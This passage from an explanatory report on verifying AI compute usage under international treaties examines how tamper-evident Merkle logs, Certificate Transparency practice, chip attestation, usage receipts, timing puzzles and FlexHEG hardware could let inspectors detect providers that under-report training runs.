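A consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose yesterday's log held three records and its root was H(h12, h3). Today the provider adds record 4 and supplies h12, h3 and h4. The inspector hashes h12 with h3 and checks the result against yesterday's root. The inspector then hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and checks that result against today's root. If both match, the first three records are the same in both logs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to an open-source log program, has a similar example and warns that readers must keep their own copies of old tree heads. Without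 yesterday's root, an inspector couldn't tell whether the provider had rebuilt the whole tree around a changed record.

### Sizes for 100,000 accelerators

If the example provider writes one record per minute for each of its 100,000 accelerators, it produces 144 million records a day, or about 1,667 a second. An inclusion proof for that day's tree needs about 28 hashes. With 32-byte hashes this is 896 bytes, whereas a hash chain would need 2.3 GB on average. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A single tree covering a year would hold 53 billion records, and an inclusion proof would need 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes. A consistency proof would be about the same size. Storing every hash in one day's tree takes around 9 GB, which is very little for a company of this size.

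Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 4 million log entries from 13 of their department's servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. A single core of a 2007 desktop computer could add 1,750 events a second, slightly more than the example provider needs. Signing took 83% of the processing time because the prototype signed a new commitment after every event. Signing only one commitment in 16 would have raised the rate to an estimated 17,000 events a second. The prototype could also produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across a disk. Even at the slower rate, proofs for 10,000 random records would take about five minutes. The prototype used SHA-1, an older hash function no longer considered safe, and a treaty log would use a stronger one. Even so, these speeds make it hard to see how a provider could refuse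 on grounds of cost.

### Somebody has to check

Crosby and Wallach designed their log for an operator that may be dishonest from the start. Clients send events to the operator, and auditors demand proofs from it. At least one auditor must be honest. Clients need to be honest only while submitting an event, because auditors can still detect a change if a client later conspires with the operator to make it. Older designs assumed that the operator was honest until someone broke in, and protected only the events logged before the break-in, so they would not help against a provider that planned to cheat from the first day.

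Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." A provider that knows nobody will compare Monday's tree head with Tuesday's can change Monday's records, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. Every tree head therefore needs some chance of being audited. A consistency proof is only about a kilobyte, so an inspectorate could easily check all of them automatically.

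Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. Suppose the provider truthfully logged a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP and later wants to show inspectors different records. It would have to change about 417 million of the 13 billion records from those 90 days, or 3.2%. If inspectors picked 100 of the 13 billion at random, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that the provider wanted to change. The provider would then have to either show the original or admit that it had no valid proof.

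One problem with using this design for a cloud provider is that the same company is both the client, whose metering system creates the events, and the operator, which runs the log. The design trusts the client when it logs an event, so inspectors would have to trust the provider to tell the truth. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge in their slides that their system cannot stop anyone from logging junk.

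### Certificate Transparency

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for catching fraudulent website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, each of which can issue one for any site. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) recount in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* that in July 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Someone may have used it for weeks before investigators discovered large-scale interception of web users in Iran.

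Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to public logs, and the major browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed promises to include it. Authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day (Treitz, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*), a scale not far from the example provider's. People have also used the logs to catch mistakes. In September 2015, Google employees found two certificates for Google subdomains that the company had never requested, three days after an authority owned by Symantec issued them.

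Google could spot those certificates because it knew which ones it had asked for. A usage log would likewise need readers who know what it should contain. Customers could check their own entries, but nobody could check the entries for a provider's internal jobs in this way.

Certificate Transparency can also catch entries that an operator leaves out. When an authority submits a certificate, the log operator returns a signed receipt in which it promises to add the certificate within a set time, often 24 hours. Some Chrome users let their browser send Google a random sample of the receipts it receives, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*, a post on a public mailing list, reported a receipt signed in September 2016 for an entry that was still missing more than a year later.

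Treitz used automated proof software to test whether the system can always identify whoever was responsible for a fraudulent certificate. Basic Certificate Transparency could do so only if the logs were honest. Auditing these receipts removed that assumption, but having readers compare tree heads did not. Comparing tree heads reveals only differences between versions, so it misses an entry that the operator left out of every version.

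A treaty could copy this by requiring the provider to give the customer a signed receipt at the start of each rental, and having customers send copies to the inspectorate. The provider could not then secretly remove an honest customer's rental from its records, though it could still remove the rental of a customer who colluded with it and withheld the receipt.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest provider could also keep two logs and show them to different parties, which is called a split view. Customer 4417, who rented 1,024 accelerators on 3 March, would see a log with the correct figure, while the inspectorate would see one listing 512. The customer's inclusion proof would work, and both logs would have valid signatures and pass their own consistency proofs every day. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, warned that readers have to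 treat each log as a trusted third party because a split view can defeat the auditing the document describes.

Readers can detect this by comparing tree heads. If the customer and the inspectorate hold signed tree heads with different roots for the same number of records, the provider must have signed two different logs. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls such evidence binding, because the operator's signatures are on both. The provider also has some protection against false accusations, which should reassure a host government worried about them. Dowling and colleagues proved that a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest log operator for omitting an entry it promised to include, as long as nobody can forge the operator's signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.

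Readers have found inconsistent logs. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), Andrew Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, reported that a log had signed conflicting tree heads. The log was also returning a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one Ayer had recorded there earlier. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020) describes a log whose operator signed two tree heads about two hours apart, and no consistency proof could connect them. Ayer noticed both problems because his monitor had kept its own copies.

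Comparing tree heads is harder when a government tries to prevent it. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers a government that shows a false log only to its targets and then tries to stop anyone from reporting it. Most systems therefore rely on a trusted public noticeboard or a separate network for exchanging tree heads. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether people who already communicate, such as software publishers and their users, could exchange them instead. For example, a cloud provider could print its latest tree head on every invoice. To maintain a split view, it would then have to track which customers had seen which log, and it would risk exposure if any of them showed an invoice to the inspectorate.

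Another approach is to have independent witnesses sign each tree head before anyone relies on it. A witness keeps the last tree head it signed, and signs a new one only after a consistency proof connects the two. Suppose five governments each run a witness, and the inspectorate accepts a tree head only if four have signed it. Two conflicting tree heads would need eight signatures between them, so at least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both. However, *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that the log can stall if too few witnesses are available. In this example, that would happen if two were offline.

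The witnesses also need to be independent of one another. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2021) note in *Privacy-Preserving & Incrementally-Deployable Support for Certificate Transparency in Tor* that an attacker can easily get past the browsers' two-log rule by controlling two logs that only look independent. Five companies in the host country would be a similarly weak set of witnesses. Witnesses run by rival governments would be much better, and they could do the work without seeing any usage records.

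If the inspectorate were the log's only reader, the provider could not show different versions to different readers, and the inspectorate could store the tree heads itself. Witnesses become useful when customers or other governments also rely on the log, or when states do not fully trust the inspectorate.

### Broken logs and innocent explanations

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor found that a log called Yeti 2022 no longer matched its own tree head. One bit was wrong in one of its 65.6 million entries, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains why the operator couldn't repair the log. Changing the entry to fit the wrong hash would have required breaking the hash function, and the operator couldn't correct the hash because it had already published a tree head for that number of entries. Browsers stopped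 relying on the log, which was the eighth to fail.

More logs failed in 2025, again because of technical faults. One of DigiCert's logs lost entries, apparently because of an overloaded database, as Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert working to address log issues*. Cloudflare withdrew its application for a family of new logs after Ayer found missing data in one of them, according to *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025). IPng Networks retired a log in September after a software bug put wrong data into two entries.

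These cases show that outsiders can spot even a tiny change in an enormous log, but also that honest operators break their logs fairly often. Under a treaty, a broken log could start a diplomatic crisis. Inspectors may sometimes work out what happened. Ayer took the correct hash for the damaged Yeti entry, flipped each bit in turn, and found that one flip produced the hash in the tree, which looks far more like an accident than fraud. Missing entries are harder to interpret, since a provider that deleted records on purpose could also blame an overloaded database.

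Browsers can cope with a failed log because certificates carry promises from several logs. A provider's usage log would have no such backup unless the treaty required one. The provider could send each record to two logs that run on different software, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to damage both. The treaty would also need to set rules in advance for judging a failure. For example, Chrome updated its policy in October 2025 to explain how it assesses the severity of log incidents and how it expects operators to respond (DeBlasio, 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

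A provider should use a different signing key for each log, so a provider with a log for each of ten data centres should use ten keys. An operator called Izenpe ran a test log and a production log with the same key. As Ayer pointed out in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016), this made it impossible for Izenpe to prove that its log had only ever grown. Anyone could have obtained two conflicting tree heads, both with valid signatures, just as in a split view. Keys can also be compromised, as happened to another log in 2020. A provider caught with two versions of its records could claim that its key had been compromised too, but the claim would be less convincing if witnesses had signed one of the versions when it was new.

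### How often, and to whom?

Until the provider delivers a tree head, it can still change the records that the tree head will cover. The longer the interval, the more computing it can do before deciding what to write down. For the example provider at 40% utilisation, the maximum amounts are:

| Time between tree heads | Accelerator-hours not yet committed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 16.8 million | 2.4 × 10^25 |
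| One day | 2.4 million | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| One hour | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| One minute | 1,667 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

A commercial timestamping service called Surety published its latest hash in a newspaper once a week. If a provider published tree heads that rarely, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP on 41% of its fleet and then decide how to record it. Daily tree heads would prevent this, but a provider that received a surprise visit at noon could still rewrite that morning's records. With a tree head every minute, it would have almost no time to change them. Like mailbox declarations in nuclear safeguards, tree heads are useful because the provider submits them before it knows what inspectors will check.

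Delivering tree heads every minute seems practical. Certificate logs have usually had 24 hours to add an entry, but Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for logs of a newer design, which Chrome began accepting in April 2025. A signed tree head is about 100 bytes, so a year of them would take about 50 MB.

Inspectors should note when each tree head arrives, since the provider controls the time written inside it. The treaty also has to deal with late deliveries. If the provider's connection fails for six hours, the provider can record 600,000 accelerator-hours however it likes. One outage would not matter much, but inspectors should be suspicious if long ones keep happening.

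It is safest for as many people as possible outside the provider's control to hold the tree heads. The inspectorate, other treaty members and customers could all keep copies, and the provider could publish them openly. A tree head reveals the number of records, but if the provider writes one record per minute for every accelerator, busy or idle, that number shows only the size of its fleet.

### Corrections, refunds and deletions

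Providers often need to correct billing records for honest reasons. Suppose 64 of customer 4417's 1,024 accelerators were broken throughout 3 March. The provider owes a refund for 1,536 accelerator-hours, or $3,072 at the customer's price of $2 an hour. It could overwrite the entry in an ordinary database, but in a tamper-evident log it adds a new entry that refers to the old one and gives the reason. The original figure of 24,576 hours stays in the log, and the corrected total is 23,040.

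The correction should state separately whether it changes the hours or only the charge. If the provider gave the same refund because customer 4417 had complained about slow support, the accelerators would still have done the work, and the hours should not change. If such refunds could reduce the recorded hours, a provider could use them to make a forbidden run look smaller. The log would preserve every such correction, but inspectors would have to notice that the corrections added up to 6.9 million hours and ask why.

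Finding the latest figure by reading through a year of corrections would be tedious. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes a log paired with a table of current values. Every change, including a deletion, is a new entry in the log, and anyone can rebuild the table by applying the entries in order. A reader can get the current value with a proof that it is in the table, but checking that the operator has applied every entry correctly requires a full audit.

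Such a table can also show efficiently that something is absent, which is impractical with a log alone. If the table has a slot for each accelerator and each minute, a missing record leaves an empty slot. The provider would have to fill that slot to hide the gap, but it could falsely write "idle", and an undeclared accelerator would have no slot.

Sometimes the provider needs to delete old data to save space or comply with a privacy law. Crosby and Wallach's method for this adds a label to each hash in the tree. The label could be the size of the largest job underneath it. The provider could then delete records of small jobs and prove that no job above an agreed size was among them. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the events in a log of 4 million and could remove 95% of the tree. Inspectors could use the same labels to request every large job and confirm that the provider's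 answer was complete. But the labels come from the records, so a large job that the provider had entered as many small ones would go undetected.

### What each adversary could still do

A tamper-evident log would work best against the corner-cutting provider. Such a provider is most likely to cheat by altering an embarrassing record after someone starts asking questions, and frequent tree heads make that very risky. The log also costs so little that the provider has little reason to resist it. But the log would not fix a meter that undercounts, and would preserve the wrong figures.

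A dishonest provider can avoid having to change its records later by lying from the start. Its software can record a forbidden run as idle time and commit to those entries on schedule. Every proof will then succeed, because the log can show only that entries haven't changed since the provider committed to them, not that they were accurate or complete. The commitments still make lying harder, because the provider can't change an entry if a customer's receipt or an employee's testimony contradicts it six months later. Hashes of network traffic could also expose a false entry, if inspectors had a trustworthy way to collect them.

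Even a state-backed provider can't rewrite records undetected once foreign governments hold the tree heads, unless the state can break the hash function. The host government could still pressure domestic witnesses, cut the connection when that suited it, or let the provider destroy the records and report a fire. Crosby and Wallach did not try to prevent destruction because they considered prevention impractical while the operator has custody of the data. Inspectors would then have a valid tree head but no records to compare it with, so the treaty would have to treat the loss of committed records as itself a serious breach, or require a sealed copy abroad.

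## Can the hardware vouch for how much it was used?

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the provider's software first wrote in it, true or false. Inspectors would have better evidence if each accelerator signed a record of its own use before that software could alter the figures. Chip makers already provide part of what this requires through attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity or state with a key held inside it. They built it in because customers who rent a machine often want proof that it is genuine and runs the right software. They did not design it to measure use, and inspectors would need much more than it provides.

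### How a chip identifies itself

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the features that Nvidia built into its H100 accelerator for this purpose. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists what someone checking the chip has to do. Put together, the process is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
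2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. It refuses to load firmware without a valid signature.
3. The chip hashes the firmware and settings that it has loaded. Engineers call these hashes "measurements", although they contain nothing about use.
4. An inspector sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
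5. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the nonce.
6. The inspector checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with reference values from the manufacturer.

The nonce prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The inspector must also check whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists four possible results for a certificate: valid, expired, invalid or revoked. The revocation response carries its own nonce, so nobody can replay an old "valid" result.

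Suppose accelerator 7,731 passes all these checks at 10:00. The inspector learns that it is a genuine chip running approved firmware, but learns nothing about what it computed before or after. Alibaba Cloud says the attestation report covers the GPU's hardware, firmware and hardware status. Reports on the main processor are similar. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists their contents as start-up events and the configuration of the hardware and firmware. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user on Nvidia's forum asked whether the report could also identify the model or program running at a given time. That information would be much closer to what a treaty would need.

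Some companies are trying to extend attestation to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys sign a record of the software first loaded, along with a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that a declared job ran as claimed. However, a developer can run a forbidden job with different software that keeps no such record.

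### What a usage receipt would need

For attestation to show how much a chip was used, the chip would also need a protected counter of the operations it performs. The counter should only go up, keep its value when the power goes off, and be impossible for the provider's software to change. The chip would include the current reading in its signed report.

With a counter like this, inspectors would not have to guess utilisation. If the counter on accelerator 7,731 rises by 1.44 × 10^18 between 10:00 and 11:00, the chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40% of the example accelerator's peak.

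A protected counter would also help inspectors check that the provider's records are complete. Like a car's odometer, which includes every trip, it would include every job run on its chip, even those the provider didn't log. Suppose inspectors read the counters on all 100,000 chips at the start and end of March and find that the total rose by 3 × 10^25 FLOP. No training run on those chips could have used more than that during the month. The provider could withhold a chip or report that it had broken, but inspectors would know which one was missing.

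The total would not show when in March the work took place. Inspectors could narrow this down by sending more nonces, because a chip can't respond to a nonce before receiving it. To date the use between readings, the chip would need a protected clock, so Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping in their requirements. A provider that could speed up the clock could make a short, intense run look like months of light use.

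### Receipts for ordinary cloud computing

Computer scientists have built usage receipts, mainly to settle billing disputes on ordinary processors. Alibi, an early system by Chen and colleagues, put an observer underneath the provider's software and used a separate security chip to show that the observer was genuine. In *VERICOUNT*, Tople, Park and colleagues objected that Alibi's users had to trust an enormous amount of code, including the entire Linux kernel. They also argued that an outside observer can record true figures and still support an unfair bill. A dishonest operating system could run the customer's program twice, feed it the same input again, or crash it halfway and restart it. The observer would correctly count the extra work and charge it to the customer.

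VeriCount therefore puts the accounting code beside the customer's program, inside an enclave. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. VeriCount used SGX, Intel's version of this feature. Because the customer's program could try to tamper with the accounting code, a special compiler confines the program to its own part of the enclave, and the provider checks the compiled code before running it. After the job, an analysis program compares the accounting record with terms agreed in advance, such as how many crashes the provider may recover from without telling the customer.

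VeriCount added only 542 lines to the code that both sides must trust. In tests on standard benchmarks and a web server, SGX programs ran 3.62% slower on average with its accounting than without it. Its measurements did not differ discernibly from those of the operating system's measuring tool.

*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that produces receipts for cloud functions, small programs that may run for less than a second. Intel's SGX had no secure way to measure how long an enclave had been running. The operating system could alter the processor's cycle count, and it could delay the reply to an enclave's request for the trusted time. S-FaaS therefore uses another Intel feature, which cancels a block of operations if anything interrupts it, so that the operating system can't secretly pause the timer. The receipts cover computing time, memory and network traffic,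 and the measurements slowed standard benchmarks by less than 6.3%.

These systems show that signed receipts can add little overhead, but both were designed for a provider that wants a higher usage figure and a customer that wants a lower one. Tople and colleagues explicitly assume that the two do not collude and that the hardware has no backdoors. The first assumption would fail under a treaty if a provider and a customer worked together to hide a forbidden training run.

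SGX also protects only code on the main processor, while nearly all the arithmetic in AI training happens on accelerators. An enclave could record that a program sent work to a GPU, but it would have to rely on the GPU's own measure of how much work it did.

### A receipt for every call

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a billing system for language models that deals with missing receipts as well as false ones. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. An AI agent may make many model calls that its user never sees, often through a broker that chooses the provider.

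Suppose a user authorises two calls, one to draft a summary and one to check it. The broker sends a bill containing the receipt for the draft twice and no receipt for the check. Each receipt carries a valid signature, and if the calls cost the same, the total is right. An auditor who checks the receipts one at a time will find nothing wrong.

Du and colleagues' system, TokenProv, has both parties sign each time a call passes from one company to another. The auditor then compares the calls that a provider accepted with the receipts in the bill. For every call *c*, the number of receipts *N*(*c*) has to satisfy:

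*N*(*c*) = 1 if the records show that a provider accepted *c*, and 0 otherwise

The dishonest bill fails because *N*(draft) is 2 and *N*(check) is 0. Anyone who kept a copy of a signed handoff can send it directly to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call just by leaving it out of the bill.

The provider must also show that the token count came from the call it accepted. It can do this with attestation, or it can commit to the details immediately and produce a cryptographic proof later if an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the time the protocol added during the calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. Postponing proofs would suit inspectors who plan to audit only a small random sample.

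Across five models, TokenProv with signed receipts added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request and achieved 94–107% of normal throughput. In a test of attacks with valid signatures, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts. Du and colleagues proved that an accepted bill is correct relative to the authenticated evidence. But if the developer and provider are the same company, or agree to sign nothing, an auditor has no handoff to compare with the bill. A treaty could require jointly signed handoffs for every rental, but this would work only if at least one party was willing to report honestly.

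### What AI accelerators record today

The H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and records its power use, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and software on the host (the ordinary computer that controls the accelerator) can interfere with them.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues wrote in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026) that even the H100 has no sealed logging, meaning a usage record that the machine's owner can't alter. Someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and a provider has that control over every machine it owns. It could perform 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, reset the counter and show the inspector almost any figure it liked.

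Attestation has improved faster than metering. In April 2025, the Nvidia system that Petrie and Aarne described for protecting and attesting GPU jobs worked only within one server. A year later, Ansari still treated the lack of support for using many GPUs together as the main limitation. In 2026, Nvidia announced full production of Vera Rubin, a platform that encrypts data and attests its hardware across a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to network cards and switches. The example provider's 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,400 such racks. Inspectors could get good evidence of which devices the racks contained and what firmware each device had loaded, but attestation would still not give them a protected total of operations performed.

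Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but says it has no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. A firmware update that made the existing counters harder to alter would be quicker. Ansari thinks this could be good enough for a national regulator dealing with cooperative providers, but it would be the weakest option for a treaty.

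### Timing a chip instead of asking it

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that would not depend on the counters or on any protected key. They propose sending the accelerator a fresh puzzle and timing the answer, because a chip that is busy with something else should respond more slowly.

They tested four kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | What a slow answer may indicate |
|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work is using the chip's many parallel units |
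| Perform a long series of steps that can't run in parallel | Something interrupted the chip, or other work shared its time |
| Multiply large matrices | The units used for AI arithmetic are busy |
| Repeatedly hash data that should fill the chip's memory | Something else occupies the memory, so the data are elsewhere |

Matrix multiplication is especially relevant because it accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Multiplying two matrices with 80,000 rows and columns takes 2 × 80,000^3, or about 10^15, operations. The example accelerator would need about one second at its peak rate, or two seconds if a hidden job were using half its capacity.

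The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole multiplication to check the answer. If the chip returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the inspector can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

allowing for rounding. A wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. The test takes about 4 × 10^10 operations, some 27,000 times fewer than the multiplication.

The hash search is noisier, because finding an answer is partly luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so an average over 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 10%. Inspectors would need several hundred puzzles to notice a job that slowed the chip by 10%.

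Monfared and colleagues present all these tests as rough indicators of use, not proofs, and don't claim that they fully resist cheating. A provider could pause its forbidden run whenever a puzzle arrived. If inspectors sent a one-second puzzle every minute, the run would lose less than 2% of its time. The provider might also keep an undeclared chip of the same type nearby just to answer puzzles.

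Puzzles could be more useful for chips that the provider says are idle. Inspectors could keep these chips busy with puzzles all the time, leaving no capacity for a secret run, as long as those chips and not others did the work. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 7,900 accelerators for a year, and keeping that many busy would draw about 5.5 MW at 700 watts per chip, before cooling. Switching the chips off and sealing their power supply would be cheaper.

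### Whom would inspectors have to trust?

Even if engineers built a protected counter, inspectors would still have to trust everyone who could affect the counter, the signing key or the certificate.

| Party | What it could do if it was dishonest or under orders |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Include a secret command that pauses the counter |
| Factory | Alter the circuit, or copy the secret keys during manufacture |
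| Holder of the firmware-signing key | Sign new firmware that counts nine operations for every ten |
| Certificate issuer | Certify a key that is not inside any real chip |
| Provider | Open the chip and extract its key, or interfere with the counter |

Having a second company verify the report does not always reduce reliance on the chip's maker. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service to check an Nvidia GPU, Intel forwards the evidence to Nvidia's verification service and includes the reply in its result. Intel independently checks its own processor, but the GPU result still depends entirely on Nvidia.

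Very few companies design and make the leading chips, and a government may be able to give orders to any of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that the leading supply chain depends essentially on Nvidia for design and TSMC, in Taiwan, for manufacturing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard this kind of concentration as an advantage because it makes new chips easier to track. But concentration also means that one compromised design or factory could affect a whole generation of accelerators.

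Suppose the US and China signed a treaty, and Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre full of Nvidia chips. An American company would have designed the counters, signed the firmware and certified the keys, so the inspectors would have little reason to trust the chips' usage records. American inspectors would probably trust the same chips much more in a Chinese data centre, but China would worry that the chips contained an American backdoor. With Chinese-designed chips, the positions would be reversed. Arms control has long faced this problem, in which the inspector needs to know that the equipment's data is genuine (authentication) and the host needs to know that the equipment does nothing beyond its agreed purpose (certification). Both are harder to establish for an accelerator than for a seismometer, because an accelerator is vastly more complicated.

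The provider has the chips in its own building, so it could try to tamper with them physically. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken Nvidia's confidential computing in practice and at low cost. Nvidia does not promise that it will resist advanced physical attacks. A valid signature alone is therefore weak evidence that a key has never left its chip.

Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips would be hard to scale up, even for a state. To falsify the receipts for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP, the example provider would have to tamper with about 7,900 accelerators. If each took a technician one day, a team of 100 could finish in a few months, which seems well within reach of a government. However, if inspectors opened 50 of the provider's 100,000 accelerators at random, they would have a 98% chance of picking at least one that had been tampered with. This would help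 only if they could recognise the tampering, and it would help much less against a flaw that let the provider change every counter remotely.

### Building a processor that both sides could trust

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a family of proposals for dealing with these problems through better hardware. The two main parts Petrie and Aarne describe are a small guarantee processor, which would monitor the accelerator and sign statements about its use, and a secure enclosure, which would protect the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

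The guarantee processor could be much simpler than the accelerator, so its designers could publish the whole design without giving away Nvidia's trade secrets. Outside experts could look for flaws in the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting whatever two of them agree on. With one American, one Chinese and one neutral processor, neither country could falsify a receipt alone. But if the American and Chinese processors disagreed, the neutral one would decide, so both governments would have a strong reason to infiltrate its manufacturer.

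In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the guarantee processor is in the network card, where all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The processor would not have to rely on the accelerator's own record of its work. It could repeat a small random sample of the calculations and check the results against what the developer had declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck roughly 0.5% of the work.

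FlexHEG could also link computation to a particular model, which a simple counter can't do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a receipt to each intermediate result as it moves between chips. The receipt would record how much computation had gone into that result. By tracing receipts back to the model's random starting values, inspectors could work out the total for the finished model.

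Inspectors adding up the chips' receipts would have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 3 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. B adds 2 units and C adds 4, and a final step, small enough to ignore, combines their results. B's receipt shows 5 units and C's shows 7, which makes 12, but the chips performed only 9. The receipts therefore need enough detail to show that both totals include the same 3 units from A.

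The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. Petrie and Aarne think a treaty that only needs verification could rely on an enclosure that shows visible evidence of tampering. An enclosure meant to prevent future misuse would also have to disable the accelerator when someone broke in. They found only four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection, and researchers had broken the protection on an older device from one of the makers. Those devices protect small security processors, so engineers would have to adapt the designs to accelerators, which give off far more heat.

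A different design by Petrie, which Ansari also describes, would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the accelerator itself. Each block would stop part of the chip when its allowance of computation ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need more transistors than this to include proper protection against physical attacks.

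FlexHEG's main weakness is that it would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that a fully integrated version would take 3.7–7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development after a manufacturer began serious work. If that work began in December 2026, the shift would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, though an attacker might find it easier to separate them from the accelerator. Meanwhile, older chips without any protection would keep working, and a cheat would use those.

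### Doing without trusted chips

The other approach is to have each side's own processors check the other's, as in the blogger nacicankaya's network taps, instead of relying on a chip that both sides trust. Both would have to trust only simple parts, such as the optical splitters, which an engineer can take apart to confirm that they contain no logic.

People who favour this approach doubt that anyone could prove an advanced chip free of backdoors. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit without adding any components, and that the sabotage is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Publishing the design helps little if inspectors can't confirm that the factory followed it. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple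 chips.

Supporters of FlexHEG have two partial answers. Sabotage is harder if the saboteur does not know which circuit will do which job, so Petrie and Aarne suggest reprogrammable chips that inspectors can configure in many equivalent ways. Also, two rival factories are unlikely to introduce the same backdoor. But this second answer is close to the low-trust approach, because its security comes from comparing processors that different parties trust.

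For a treaty in the next few years, the low-trust approach seems more promising. Engineers could add its equipment to existing data centres, perhaps within months, and it doesn't require China to trust Nvidia or the US to trust a Chinese designer. But equipment outside the accelerator monitors only the traffic going in and out, so inspectors have to infer what happened inside. Somebody must still guard the equipment against physical tampering, and neither approach covers data centres that inspectors don't know about.

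The two approaches can also work together. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the four with checks built into chips all included measurements from outside the chips as well. If a receipt shows that a rack did almost no work while its power meter shows it ran at full load, inspectors have good reason to investigate, even if they don't fully trust either device.

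### Knowing where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to deployment than usage receipts. A trusted server sends an accelerator a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away. The provider can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method depends on the signing key staying in the chip, because anyone with a copy could reply from where the chip is supposed to be.

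US politicians have taken up the idea as a way to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a year after enactment for the requirement to take effect. The mechanism could be a location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman objects that inspections should be random, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand.

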